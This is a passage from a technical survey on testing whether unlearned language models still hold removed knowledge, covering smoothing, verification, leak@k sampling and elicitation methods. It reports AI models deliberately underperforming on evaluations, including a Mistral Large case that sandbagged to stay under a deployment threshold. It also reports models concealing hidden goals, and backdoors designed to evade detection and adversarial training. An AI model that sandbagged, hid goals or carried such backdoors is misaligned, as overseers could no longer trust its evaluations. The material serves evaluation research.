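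The same mathematics applies to leaks if f is a grader's verdict on a noisy copy of an unlearned model. Suppose that 10,000 copies, each with fresh noise in its weights, produce no leak on some question. The 95% upper limit on the leak rate is then 0.03%. If an attacker moves the weights a distance σ in the worst direction and adds the same noise, the limit rises to 0.75%. It reaches 7.6% at 2σ and 33% at 3σ, and for larger moves it places almost no restriction on the leak rate.

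This guarantee applies only to the smoothed model. The original model, run without noise, could leak every time, because a single point has zero probability under a Gaussian distribution. A developer who wants the guarantee must add noise whenever the model runs, but an attacker who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

The guarantee also covers only small changes around one tested input. A differently worded question may produce activations far outside the radius. In an image, a change of length 1 could turn a single pixel from black to white, or shift a thousand pixels by 8 levels out of 255. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues obtained correct, certified answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, but only 12% at a radius of 3. Certifying the larger radius took four times as much noise, and ordinary accuracy fell from 67% to 44%.

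*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions that protect regions of other shapes, and also a line of negative results about smoothing. Even with a better-shaped region, someone would still have to show that it contains the attacks that matter.

### Misleading gradients

Worst-case search avoids the √d penalty only if the gradient points in a useful direction. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference, all meant to protect image classifiers against attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on gradients that gave attackers little or no useful guidance. The vulnerable inputs still existed, and attacks designed to get around the unhelpful gradients found them.

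The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways in which this happens:

- A defence can shatter the gradient with a step that has no useful derivative. Rounding is an example: its output stays constant and then jumps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere.
- A defence can randomise the model or its input, so that each gradient reflects one random draw. An attacker can often recover the overall direction by averaging over many draws.
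- A long chain of computations can make the gradient explode or vanish. If each of 20 steps shrinks it to a tenth, the final signal is 10^−20 of its original size.

An unlearned model could have the same problem by accident. Many networks contain ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If unlearning has pushed a unit's input below zero, small changes to that input have no effect on the output, so the gradient through the unit is zero. A capability that depends on the unit might return after a larger change, but this can't be seen from the gradient.

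Testers can look for signs that a gradient-based search has been misled. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) counts it as strong evidence of misleading gradients if attacks without access to a model's internals succeed where gradient-based attacks fail, because gradient-based attackers have more information. Athalye and colleagues also list cases in which random sampling finds failures that a gradient-based search missed, or in which an attack with no size limit still fails. Random tests are therefore a useful check on a search, even when they are a poor substitute for it.

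Passing these checks is not enough, though. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject noise into a network and concluded that the usual list of five signs misses some cases of gradient obfuscation. So when Li and colleagues' prompt search produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, this could mean that the knowledge was gone, that no prompt could reach it, or that the gradient was a poor guide.

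### Local optima and flat landscapes

Even an accurate gradient shows only which way is uphill from the current position. A search that follows it may stop at a local optimum, which scores better than everything nearby but worse than the best point overall. The usual remedy is to restart the search from many random points.

We can treat each search as one random test if it starts from an independent random point. Let q be the share of starting points from which the search would find a leak. After n failed searches, the 95% upper limit on q is about 3/n, as for any n random tests that find nothing, so a hundred failures are still consistent with a leak that 3% of starting points would reach. Search is still much more powerful than sampling when a large share of starting points lead to a tiny target. But the limit applies only to the search algorithm used, and a better one might reach the same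 leak from half of all starting points.

Worst-case search can fail when partial progress doesn't change the score. Suppose a model reveals an answer only after an eight-token password, drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10^36 possible passwords. If each correct token raised the score a little, a tester could find the password one position at a time, in at most 256,000 attempts. But if the score doesn't change until all eight tokens are right, a search over prompts does no better than guessing. A tester with access to the model's internals might still get around the password check by editing activations or weights, so the failure of one kind of search is little evidence that the others would fail.

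### Why exact verification is hard

One could try to prove that no bad input exists instead of searching for one. This is possible in principle for networks built from ReLU units, because each unit is either active and passes its input on, or inactive and outputs zero. Once we fix the state of every unit, the network becomes linear, and standard methods can decide whether any input in the chosen range produces the forbidden output.

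Each ReLU unit has two states, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90, which is too many to check one by one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids checking most of them. It first solves the linear part of the problem while ignoring the ReLU constraints, then repairs the violations, and considers a unit's two states separately only when it has to. As *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains, the bounds Reluplex derives along the way often show that a unit can have only one state. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove properties of networks with 300 ReLU units each, designed to run on board aircraft.

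They also proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that anyone can quickly check whether a given input breaks the property, but an efficient method for finding such an input in every case would also solve tens of thousands of other hard problems efficiently. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow, 2026) explains that either all of these problems have efficient algorithms or none do. Nobody has settled which, so the claim that exact verification has no efficient general algorithm rests on the widely held assumption that none do, written P ≠ NP.

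A single bad input proves that a network fails to satisfy a property. But unless the classes NP and coNP are equal, which is another open question, some networks satisfy a property and have no short proof that they do. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, though, and a particular network may be easy to verify.

Some lower bounds in computer science make a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This was the conjecture that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with n yes-or-no variables, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. AI models refuted it in October 2026, so proofs that assume it no longer establish their bounds on verification. Those bounds could still be true, as *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) points out for results of this kind in general. NP-completeness never depended on the hypothesis. The refutation also doesn't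 make verification easier in practice. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input that would fit in any computer's memory.

Size is the more immediate obstacle. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods had only handled networks with up to about 100,000 activations, and that networks of that size needed special training that limited what they could learn. Researchers are still extending the approach, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts it to the convolutional networks common in image recognition. A language model with seven billion parameters has several hundred thousand similar units for every token it processes. Many such models also use smooth units instead of ReLUs, and attention layers that multiply activations together, so fixing each unit's state would not make them linear.

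Conservative methods are faster. They calculate an outer limit on a network's possible outputs, and the result either certifies the property or is inconclusive. An inconclusive result does not mean that a bad input exists, and the limits tend to be too loose to be useful for large networks. Both kinds of method also need a precise definition of the forbidden output. It is easy to specify that an aircraft controller must not turn left, but nobody has a formula for every text that would reveal a piece of hazardous biology.

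### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A dishonest trainer can make the problem even harder. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company hides a backdoor so that anyone with a secret key can get a loan approved by slightly altering an application, perhaps changing only the last few digits of the amount requested.

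Their first construction uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, a secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them. The trainer adds a routine to the model that checks whether some small details of the input form a valid signature for the rest. If they do, the model changes its decision; otherwise, it behaves exactly as the original would.

A tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. Neither random sampling nor a search over inputs can do this efficiently, as long as the signature scheme is secure and the tester can only submit inputs and see outputs. Seeing some altered applications doesn't help, because a signature for one input doesn't work for another. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that they can build these backdoors to survive further training by gradient descent, so fine-tuning may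 not reveal or remove them.

A tester who can read the weights might notice the signature checker, so Goldwasser and colleagues construct backdoors for two simpler kinds of model that stay hidden even from someone with the weights and the training data. One uses random Fourier features, which are waves with randomly chosen directions and frequencies. The other is a network with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. In both, the trainer replaces ordinary random numbers with numbers that look equally random but contain a secret pattern.

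The proofs assume that the tester runs in polynomial time and that certain problems of finding hidden patterns are hard. For random Fourier features, the problem is Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as some long-studied problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). For the ReLU networks, it is sparse principal component analysis, the problem of finding a direction with few non-zero entries hidden in noisy data.

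Recent AI-driven work has weakened some lattice assumptions, but apparently not the ones relevant here. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a new quantum attack on structured lattices, which still needs far too much computation to be practical. It reports no improved attack by Anthropic on mainstream systems built on unstructured lattices. It also reports some findings that strengthen those systems' theoretical basis. The hardness proof for Continuous Learning With Errors uses general lattices, which lack the structure that the new attack exploits.

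Adding noise to the input can disable a backdoor without finding it, in much the same way as randomized smoothing. The defender needs to know roughly how large the secret alteration to the input must be to trigger the backdoor. A trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs an alteration so large that the noise required to block it would also ruin the model's ordinary answers.

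These theorems concern classifiers whose trainer deliberately hid a backdoor. They give no reason to think that a developer who unlearns in good faith would create a signature checker by accident. But under their assumptions, they do rule out any efficient test that could clear every possible model. An outside attacker without the key would have to forge a signature to use the backdoor, as the tester would, so the danger comes from the trainer and anyone who obtains the key.

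## Noise tests on models with a known hidden behaviour

When a test of an unlearned model finds nothing, the tester can't tell whether the capability is gone or the test missed it. To measure how often tests miss, researchers plant an ability or a secret in a model and see whether a tester can find it without inside information. They also run the same test on models with nothing hidden to measure the rate of false alarms.

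*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) introduced the most widely used kind of planted behaviour, the password-locked model, which performs well only when the prompt contains a secret password. To make one, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues fine-tuned a capable model on prompts with the password paired with strong answers, and prompts without it paired with answers from a much weaker model. The finished model keeps its full ability but imitates the weaker model by default.

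The score with the password shows what the model can do, and the score without it is where the tester starts. We can then measure a test by how much of the gap it closes:

recovery = (score under test − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

Prompts alone closed very little of the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues tried worked examples, simple jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's restrictions) and guesses at the password, but only prompts very close to the real password raised the score. A password lock is therefore a clear case of suppression that ordinary testing would miss. It may also resemble failed unlearning. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn that shallow unlearning could accidentally make a model conceal an ability.

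### Adding noise to the weights

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tried fuzzing on models that were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Their method works as follows:

1. Score the unaltered model on a benchmark, and call this score b.
2. Add a random number to every weight, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Score the noisy model on the same questions.
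3. Do this with fresh noise for each value of σ from 0 to 0.01, in steps of 0.0001. Beyond 0.01, the models became incoherent.
4. Take the highest score, m, and calculate the improvement ratio, m/b.
5. Run the whole sweep five times with different random seeds, and keep the highest ratio.

Each test scores about 500 noisy models, and the highest of so many scores will often beat the baseline by luck. A ratio slightly above 1 is therefore no evidence of a hidden ability.

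Tice and colleagues first told five open models to give wrong answers. In all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, the improvement ratio was significantly higher than when the prompt asked the same model for correct answers. They then tested two password-locked models, as well as one model that underperformed without any instruction to do so. Some of their results were:

| Model and benchmark | Cause of underperformance | Ratio when underperforming | Ratio otherwise |
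|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, WMDP | Prompt | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Prompt | 10.29 | 1.03 |
| Mistral-7B, WMDP | Password lock | 3.12 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, school maths | Password lock | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Large, school maths | Note in a file | 1.52 | 1.08 |

Mistral Large was prompted to do its best, but one of the files it opened contained a note in which the developer said they would not deploy a model that did too well at maths. It got 66.6% of 30 problems right and explained in its written reasoning that it was giving wrong answers to stay under a threshold. Two noisy versions got all 30 right and didn't mention the note. This is unlikely to be luck, because a model that gets two thirds of such problems right would get all 30 right at most about five times in a million attempts.

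The improvement ratio can exaggerate a recovery because it depends on the starting score. A rise from 2% to 10% gives a ratio of 5, and so does a rise from 20% to 100%. Phi-3-medium's ratio of more than 10 means its baseline was below 10%, on questions where guessing would score about 25%. To score that low, it must have identified many of the right answers and avoided them. If noise had only made it guess at random, the ratio would still have been at least 2.5, so a high ratio alone does not show that knowledge has returned.

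Tice and colleagues also fixed σ at its best value for three of their models and drew up to 100 noise vectors. The best score kept rising with more draws, but at a different rate for each model, so a tester can't work out from a few failed draws how many more would be enough.

### Adding noise to the activations

Adding noise to activations has produced weaker results. In 2025 experiments, researchers prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer like a toddler who can't count, then added random vectors to its activations at layer 7 of 28. The noise often restored correct arithmetic when the model had to answer at once, but helped only moderately when it reasoned step by step.

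The same approach largely failed on one of Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked maths models. On 32 random problems, noise did not improve performance at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. At temperature 1, where it samples tokens in proportion to their probability, the best of 100 noise vectors improved performance slightly.

A small gain can be luck when it comes from the best of 100 attempts. If the locked model solves 3% of problems and noise makes no difference, the best of 100 runs on 32 problems would still get at least four right (12.5%) about 78% of the time. The gain was also too small to be useful for training. When the experimenter repeatedly fine-tuned the locked model on its best noisy answers, the noise never really helped.

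Tice and colleagues may have done so much better partly because many of their benchmarks were multiple-choice, so a noisy model needed to produce only one correct letter. A written solution can run to hundreds of tokens. If noise left each token with a 99% chance of being usable, only 13% of 200-token solutions would be usable. But this can't be the whole explanation, because their school maths problems also required written reasoning. The ratio of 5 for DeepSeek Math may partly reflect a very low baseline, and noise in the weights may disrupt a lock more easily than noise at one layer.

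The choice of layer probably matters too. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) propose that early layers write a signal to underperform along one direction in the activations, and that a later layer reads it and selects an answer. They tested this by replacing the activation's component along that direction with its average value when the model was answering honestly. At a well-chosen layer, this edit closed at least 70% of the performance gap in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%.

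If the edit came too early, later layers could write the signal again, and if it came too late, the model's answer was already determined. Random noise at a single layer presumably has the same problem. The √d argument also implies that only a small part of the noise would lie along the direction that matters.

Tan and colleagues found the direction by comparing each model's locked and honest states. Someone testing an unlearned model has no honest state to compare, although the original model may serve a similar purpose, as it did in Łucki and colleagues' attack on Zephyr. The edit also failed on all 15 locks that Tan and colleagues had strengthened with circuit breaking, with median recovery of at most 5% for each of the three models. Circuit breaking had spread the lock across the whole activation in many layers, so no single direction controlled it.

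### Drawing out secrets

Some models have a planted secret instead of a locked ability. In one audit, researchers asked a model with a hidden goal what might explain its odd behaviour. It revealed the goal in roughly 0.1 to 0.2% of its answers without noise, and in about 0.7% with activation noise at the best strength they tried. For a 95% chance of seeing the goal at least once, a tester would need about 430 answers with noise, or 1,500 to 3,000 without it. The tester would also have to recognise the true answer among hundreds of wrong or strange ones.

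Noise may work better than that audit suggests. The model's developers had trained it not to reveal its goal, so its concealment may have been more like a reflex than a strategy. People who call fuzzing "getting the model drunk" point out that drunk people keep their reflexes but plan badly. If models are similar, noise should work better on a model that has to reason about what to conceal. The auditors also tried only one kind of noise, a single random vector added at every token in the middle layers.

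In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested other ways of drawing out secrets from three kinds of model. The first gave hints about a word but would never say it. The second followed encoded instructions but would not decode them for the user. The third answered as though it knew the user's gender but denied knowing it. A second model then tried to guess the secret from each technique's output.

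The techniques that did best across all three wrote the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and let the model continue. This needs no access to the weights or activations. It probably works because the training mostly taught the models to open with a denial, and supplying the opening skips that step. A tester who can guess how the suppression works may therefore not need noise.

### Optimised vectors instead of random ones

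A tester can also look for activation changes that have unusually large effects, as MELBO ("mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors") does. MELBO adds a vector of fixed length at one layer and uses gradients to find the directions that most change the activations several layers later. It doesn't require the password or any correct answers. The effect of a random vector tends to fade through the network, so a direction whose effect persists is more likely to control something important.

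MELBO is a form of worst-case search, although it looks for any large effect rather than one particular ability. In the Qwen experiments, it made the model reveal the real reason for an answer more often than random noise did. The MELBO vectors that worked were also much shorter than the random ones, though they sometimes produced more erratic text.

*Deep Causal Transcoding* describes a successor to MELBO that trains a small neural network to predict how a change at an earlier layer affects a later one. Each hidden unit in the small network supplies one candidate direction. In a test on a password-locked version of DeepSeek Math 7B, the method learned 512 directions from eight maths questions. The experimenter used 32 other questions to choose the direction that worked best, then measured its effect on a further 100.

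The locked model scored 3% without the password and 65% with it. Adding the chosen vector raised the locked score to 23%, which recovered (23 − 3)/(65 − 3), or 32%, of the gap. The final score came from new questions, so it isn't inflated by having selected the vector that scored best. The gain is large enough to refute a claim that the ability is gone, but treating 23% as the model's maximum would badly underestimate what it can do.

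### Noise in the auditing game

Most of these experimenters knew which models had a hidden behaviour, but Taylor and colleagues, mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a blind test. A red team produced five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks. Two of the five had password locks, which made Cedar underperform on many tasks and Oak only on a set of cybersecurity puzzles. The red team gave the three models that weren't sandbagging harmless quirks, such as switching languages, to cause false alarms.

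In 160 person-hours without training the models, the blue team classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one locked model and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. When it could fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly.

Nobody used fuzzing during the game, but Taylor and colleagues tried it on Cedar and Oak afterwards, when they already knew the answers. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they were not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018) but small compared with the reported spreads between tasks of 0.116 and 0.076. If these are standard deviations and the ratios are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen sandbagging task would have a higher ratio than a randomly chosen non-sandbagging task only about two times in three.

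Noise sometimes improved Cedar and Oak even with the password in the prompt, which should have stopped any sandbagging. A model can also fall short of its best because the prompt or answer format doesn't suit it, which is known as under-elicitation. Taylor and colleagues concluded that fuzzing could not distinguish under-elicitation from sandbagging. They had seen much larger ratios, typically around 2, in models prompted to underperform, so success on prompted models is a poor guide to success on trained ones.

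Failing to separate the two causes matters less when the claim is that a capability is gone. The blue team had to decide whether a model was hiding something, but a tester of an unlearned model only needs to know whether it can still do the task. Scoring reliably above a retrained control would show that it can, whatever had held it back. The small gains are a more serious problem. Even one of the clearer cases, Cedar on a set of difficult science questions, had a ratio of only about 1.25. At that ratio, a locked score of 30% would rise to 37.5%, which could easily be luck on a short test after hundreds of noisy attempts.

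### Fine-tuning the same kinds of model

Fine-tuning recovers far more performance from locked models. On tasks with long answers, such as maths and programming, Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on a single good solution often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on one branch of mathematics also restored performance on the others.

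Taylor and colleagues likewise restored Cedar and Oak to full performance on a task by training them on one worked example from it. Some honest models also improved, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training Cedar on one task usually improved its performance on others, but training Oak on other tasks barely changed its cybersecurity score. A tester who fine-tuned Oak only on general reasoning problems would therefore have missed the lock on its cybersecurity ability.

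Good worked examples are not always available. When Greenblatt and colleagues could only mark answers right or wrong, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its successful attempts. This still recovered most of the programming ability in many cases. It did worse on maths when the locked model imitated a weaker model that solved hardly any problems, because there were too few successes to reward. It failed altogether when the lock made the model produce random tokens.

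*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) tested elicitation methods on models whose locks were strengthened with circuit breaking. Tan and colleagues report that conventional activation steering largely failed on those models, while Taylor and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that fine-tuning on a few examples is effective. Results differ for a less demanding method, which trains a model to stop refusing harmful requests in the hope of restoring other abilities. It worked for Hofstätter and colleagues, but in the auditing game it restored nothing and made most scores worse.

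A training example is more effective than noise because it produces a gradient that points towards correct answers. But it may also teach the model something new, which makes it harder to claim that the ability was there all along. Noise avoids this problem because random numbers contain no biology. If a noisy model reliably scores above chance on hazardous biology, the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

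### Backdoors and their triggers

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) planted harmful behaviour instead of a useful ability. Its models behaved normally until a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt, after which some repeated a hostile sentence and others wrote insecure code. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), ordinary safety training failed to remove these backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

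In adversarial training, a red team looks for prompts that make the model misbehave, and the developer trains the model to behave well on them. If none of those prompts contains the backdoor's trigger, the model can learn to pass every one of them and still misbehave when the trigger appears.

A test can also come close to a trigger without setting it off. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried its detection method on an open copy of a sleeper agent. The phrases the method ranked highest were close in meaning to the trigger, which concerned deployment, but none of them set off the backdoor. A tester who watched only for the bad behaviour would have counted every one as a clean result.

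Bullwinkel and colleagues instead try to recover the trigger itself. Models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor, so the researchers prompt the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and collect 510 continuations under different sampling settings. Many of these contain pieces of the original examples, including the trigger. The scanner finds recurring fragments and adds each one to the start of ordinary prompts. A real trigger makes the output more predictable and very different from normal, and it changes the pattern of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another.

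The scanner uses random sampling followed by a search, and it needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always produced the same output, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, that result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 21%. For backdoors that produced insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models.

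The scanner's task is easier than guessing a complete password, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Some larger models needed three or more tokens. Tan and colleagues found something similar with password locks. They stored the internal values that a password produces in a model's attention layers and inserted them into runs without the password. Values from a wrong password in the same format restored the locked ability as fully as values from the right one.

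These near misses guide a search toward the trigger. An attacker could prevent this by training the model to ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists such triggers among those the scanner may miss. The signature-based backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues would give no partial signal.

### From planted behaviours to natural ones

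When a noise test fails to reveal an ability known to be locked behind a password, that is strong evidence that the test can miss hidden abilities. Activation noise left a password-locked maths model at or near its locked score, although the password would have raised that score to 65%. A similar result on an unlearned model therefore can't establish that an ability is gone. Success in finding planted behaviours is harder to generalise, because whoever plants a behaviour also decides how hard it is to find.

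Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why their locks may be unusually easy to undo. A password lock can rely on one simple condition, whereas a natural failure to show an ability may depend on the context in complicated ways. They had also trained most of their models to do the hidden task well, which may make the ability easier to recover than it would be naturally. In a small experiment, models that had a lock from the start of training did eventually unlock, but they needed two to four times as many examples as models that acquired one later through fine-tuning.

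Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones. The red team in the auditing game trained Cedar to copy a weaker model's probabilities for each token, so its mistakes looked genuine. A model that worked out for itself when to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, as Mistral Large did. Taylor and colleagues accept that real sandbagging could be easier or harder to detect than theirs. Yan, Mo and colleagues raise the same problem for backdoors in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. Detectors score well on standard benchmarks, so the researchers varied how they planted the backdoors to test whether the detectors would still work.

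The number of models with planted behaviours is usually small as well. Taylor and colleagues used ten across a trial game and the final one, and say that this is too few for statistical guarantees. A test that found all of five planted behaviours could still miss up to 45% of others made in the same way, at 95% confidence. That figure would not apply to an unlearned model, because its capability was suppressed in a different way. An unlearned model also has no password to reveal its true score. Testers can't tell from its score before unlearning how much of the capability remains, so they can't calculate how much a noise test has missed.

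## Repeated sampling of models that were made to forget

TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, has no password, but its retrained control partly makes up for that. It is therefore a good place to try the simplest kind of random sampling, asking an unlearned model the same question many times.

### What the most probable answer hides

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, usually with two settings. The temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a low temperature favours the most likely tokens. Top-p keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p.

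Suppose a model has to name a fictional author's field. It gives "geology" a probability of 50%, "psychology" 30% and "leadership", the answer it should have forgotten, 20%.

| Decoding | Chance of "leadership" |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% |
| T = 1, p = 1 | 20% |
| T = 0.2, p = 1 | 0.9% |
| T = 1, p = 0.2 | 0% |

In the last row, "geology" alone reaches the 20% cut-off, so sampling gives the same result as greedy decoding. This probably explains why Reisizadeh and colleagues found that top-p mattered more than temperature on TOFU. With p = 0.2, leakage hardly rose with more samples, even at T = 1. A tester who samples thousands of answers at a low top-p may learn little more than they would from one greedy answer.

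An unlearned model can still retain a fact and produce the whole answer after sampling a single unlikely token. In one example from MUSE-News, a benchmark built on BBC articles, the forgotten answer was a price of £45.50. After the pound sign, the unlearned model gave the digit 4 a probability of only 18%. Once it had written "£45.5", it gave the final zero 86%. These figures are averages over just two leaking answers.

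An average leak rate can hide leaks that appear only with sampling. With greedy decoding, a TOFU model unlearned with NPO (negative preference optimisation) gave the forgotten answer to 19% of 400 questions. With sampling, its average leak rate was almost the same, at 20.5%, because two changes nearly cancelled out. Questions that hadn't leaked with greedy decoding now leaked 10.7% of the time, while those that had leaked now did so only 62.4% of the time.

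### Measuring the most revealing of k answers

Leak@k avoids this problem by scoring the most revealing answer instead of the average one. If S₁ to Sₖ are the scores of k independently sampled answers to a question, each between 0 (no leak) and 1 (a full leak), then:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)]

The obvious way to estimate this is to sample k answers and take the highest score. That is right on average but noisy. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead sample a larger number n, and average the highest score over every possible group of k answers from the n. When each answer either leaks or doesn't, and c of them leak, this comes to:

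estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k answers that contain no leak. If two of five answers leak and k = 2, three of the ten possible pairs contain no leak, so the estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Putting the observed leak rate of 40% into the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, would give 0.64, and estimates made this way are too low on average.

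For each TOFU question, Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 200 answers. A single leak among the 200 gives an estimated leak@128 of 0.64 for that question, and two give 0.87, so a high score at k = 128 doesn't mean a model leaks often. A second model graded each answer by judging whether it implied the correct one, a measure called an entailment score. The grader's false alarms also add up, as they do in tests for harmful answers.

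### What the control changes

The TOFU experiments used a Llama model with one billion parameters, and the forget set covered 20 authors. NPO penalises a model for giving a forget-set answer more probability than the original model did. The NPO-trained model's score rose from 0.206 at k = 1 to 0.745 at k = 128, while the score of the control, which never saw the facts, rose from 0.169 to 0.622. Most of the NPO-trained model's increase would therefore have happened without any memory of the authors, so the increase alone does not show a serious failure.

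Subtracting the control's score gives a better idea of what each model still knows. These results are for T = 1 and p = 1, and the retain score is the average entailment score on questions the model should still answer:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 128 | Excess at k = 1 | Excess at k = 128 | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 | +0.119 | +0.264 | 0.369 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.835 | +0.092 | +0.213 | 0.364 |
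| NPO+ENT | 0.246 | 0.764 | +0.077 | +0.142 | 0.377 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | +0.037 | +0.123 | 0.369 |
| Retrained control | 0.169 | 0.622 | 0 | 0 | 0.382 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.602 | −0.120 | −0.020 | 0.377 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 | −0.060 | −0.070 | 0.350 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.149 | −0.159 | −0.473 | 0.235 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 | −0.168 | −0.581 | 0.397 |

Even the original model, which was trained on all the facts, beat the control by only 0.264 at k = 128. GradDiff, which adds a retain-set loss to gradient ascent, kept about four fifths of that advantage. NPO kept 47% of it, compared with 31% at k = 1. Repeated sampling therefore revealed some knowledge that single answers missed, though much less than the raw scores suggest.

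Taking more samples does not always make the comparison clearer. The original model's excess peaked at 0.283 at k = 32 and then fell, because the control also guessed more of the answers. If every answer has some chance of appearing, both scores approach 1 as k grows, and the difference disappears.

Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance in how the control was trained. When Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated the whole measurement 25 times on one unlearned model, the standard deviation at k = 128 was only 0.007. But those repeats capture only the randomness of sampling, and a control trained with a different random seed might guess better or worse.

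### Models that score below the control

Four of the methods score below the control. One possible reason is that the model has stopped working properly. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) gives the extreme case of a network with random weights, which holds no information about the deleted data but behaves nothing like a model retrained with the usual procedure. PMC, which trains a model on its own preferred answers, may have partly damaged the model, since its retain score fell from 0.369 to 0.235.

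Their example is also relevant to *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), which proposes that testers check whether an unlearned model's internal representations resemble those of a retrained one. A structured difference may indicate leftover knowledge, but a lack of resemblance alone does not prove that any remains.

A low average can also hide individual leaks. BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO, scores below the control at every k. But when asked for the field of an invented author called Ji-Yeon Park, it gave the right answer, leadership, in the most revealing of 128 samples, while the control's most revealing answer, psychology, was still wrong. One such case could be luck, because leadership is a plausible guess. An author's full name is much harder to guess, and the NPO model produced the right name where the control produced a wrong one. A tester should therefore compare the two models question by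 question and give most weight to the facts that the control never guesses.

LoUK's score starts far below the control's but almost catches up by k = 128. Between k = 64 and k = 128 it rises by 0.122, about twice the control's 0.057, so it would probably overtake the control with a few hundred samples. We would expect this pattern if unlearning had made the right answers unlikely without removing them.

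On MUSE-News, the control sometimes gave correct answers that look impossible to guess. One question was which number would replace bus route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. The control, a model retrained without the article, correctly answered 669 in the most revealing of 64 samples. Within 128 samples, it also gave the correct number of job cuts at Vodafone, 11,000. It may have guessed these figures or learned them elsewhere, but a tester without the control would have counted the same answers from an unlearned model as failures of unlearning.

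WMDP-Bio has no exact control, and repeated sampling makes its multiple-choice scores hard to interpret. A model guessing at random would answer 90% of questions correctly at least once in eight attempts, so the rise in RMU's multiple-choice score with more samples isn't evidence of knowledge by itself. Free-form answers are more informative, and RMU's leaked more as the number of samples grew, with T = 1 and p = 1.

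The NPO model's multiple-choice score stayed at 26% however many answers Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the NPO model chose it 94% of the time, compared with 12% for the original model. Its free-form answers were mostly gibberish, so the flat score doesn't show that the knowledge was cleanly removed.

### Training a model to pass the test

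Reisizadeh and colleagues also developed RULE (robust unlearning under leak@k), which uses repeated sampling as part of the unlearning itself. On TOFU, it works as follows:

1. Unlearn the model in the usual way.
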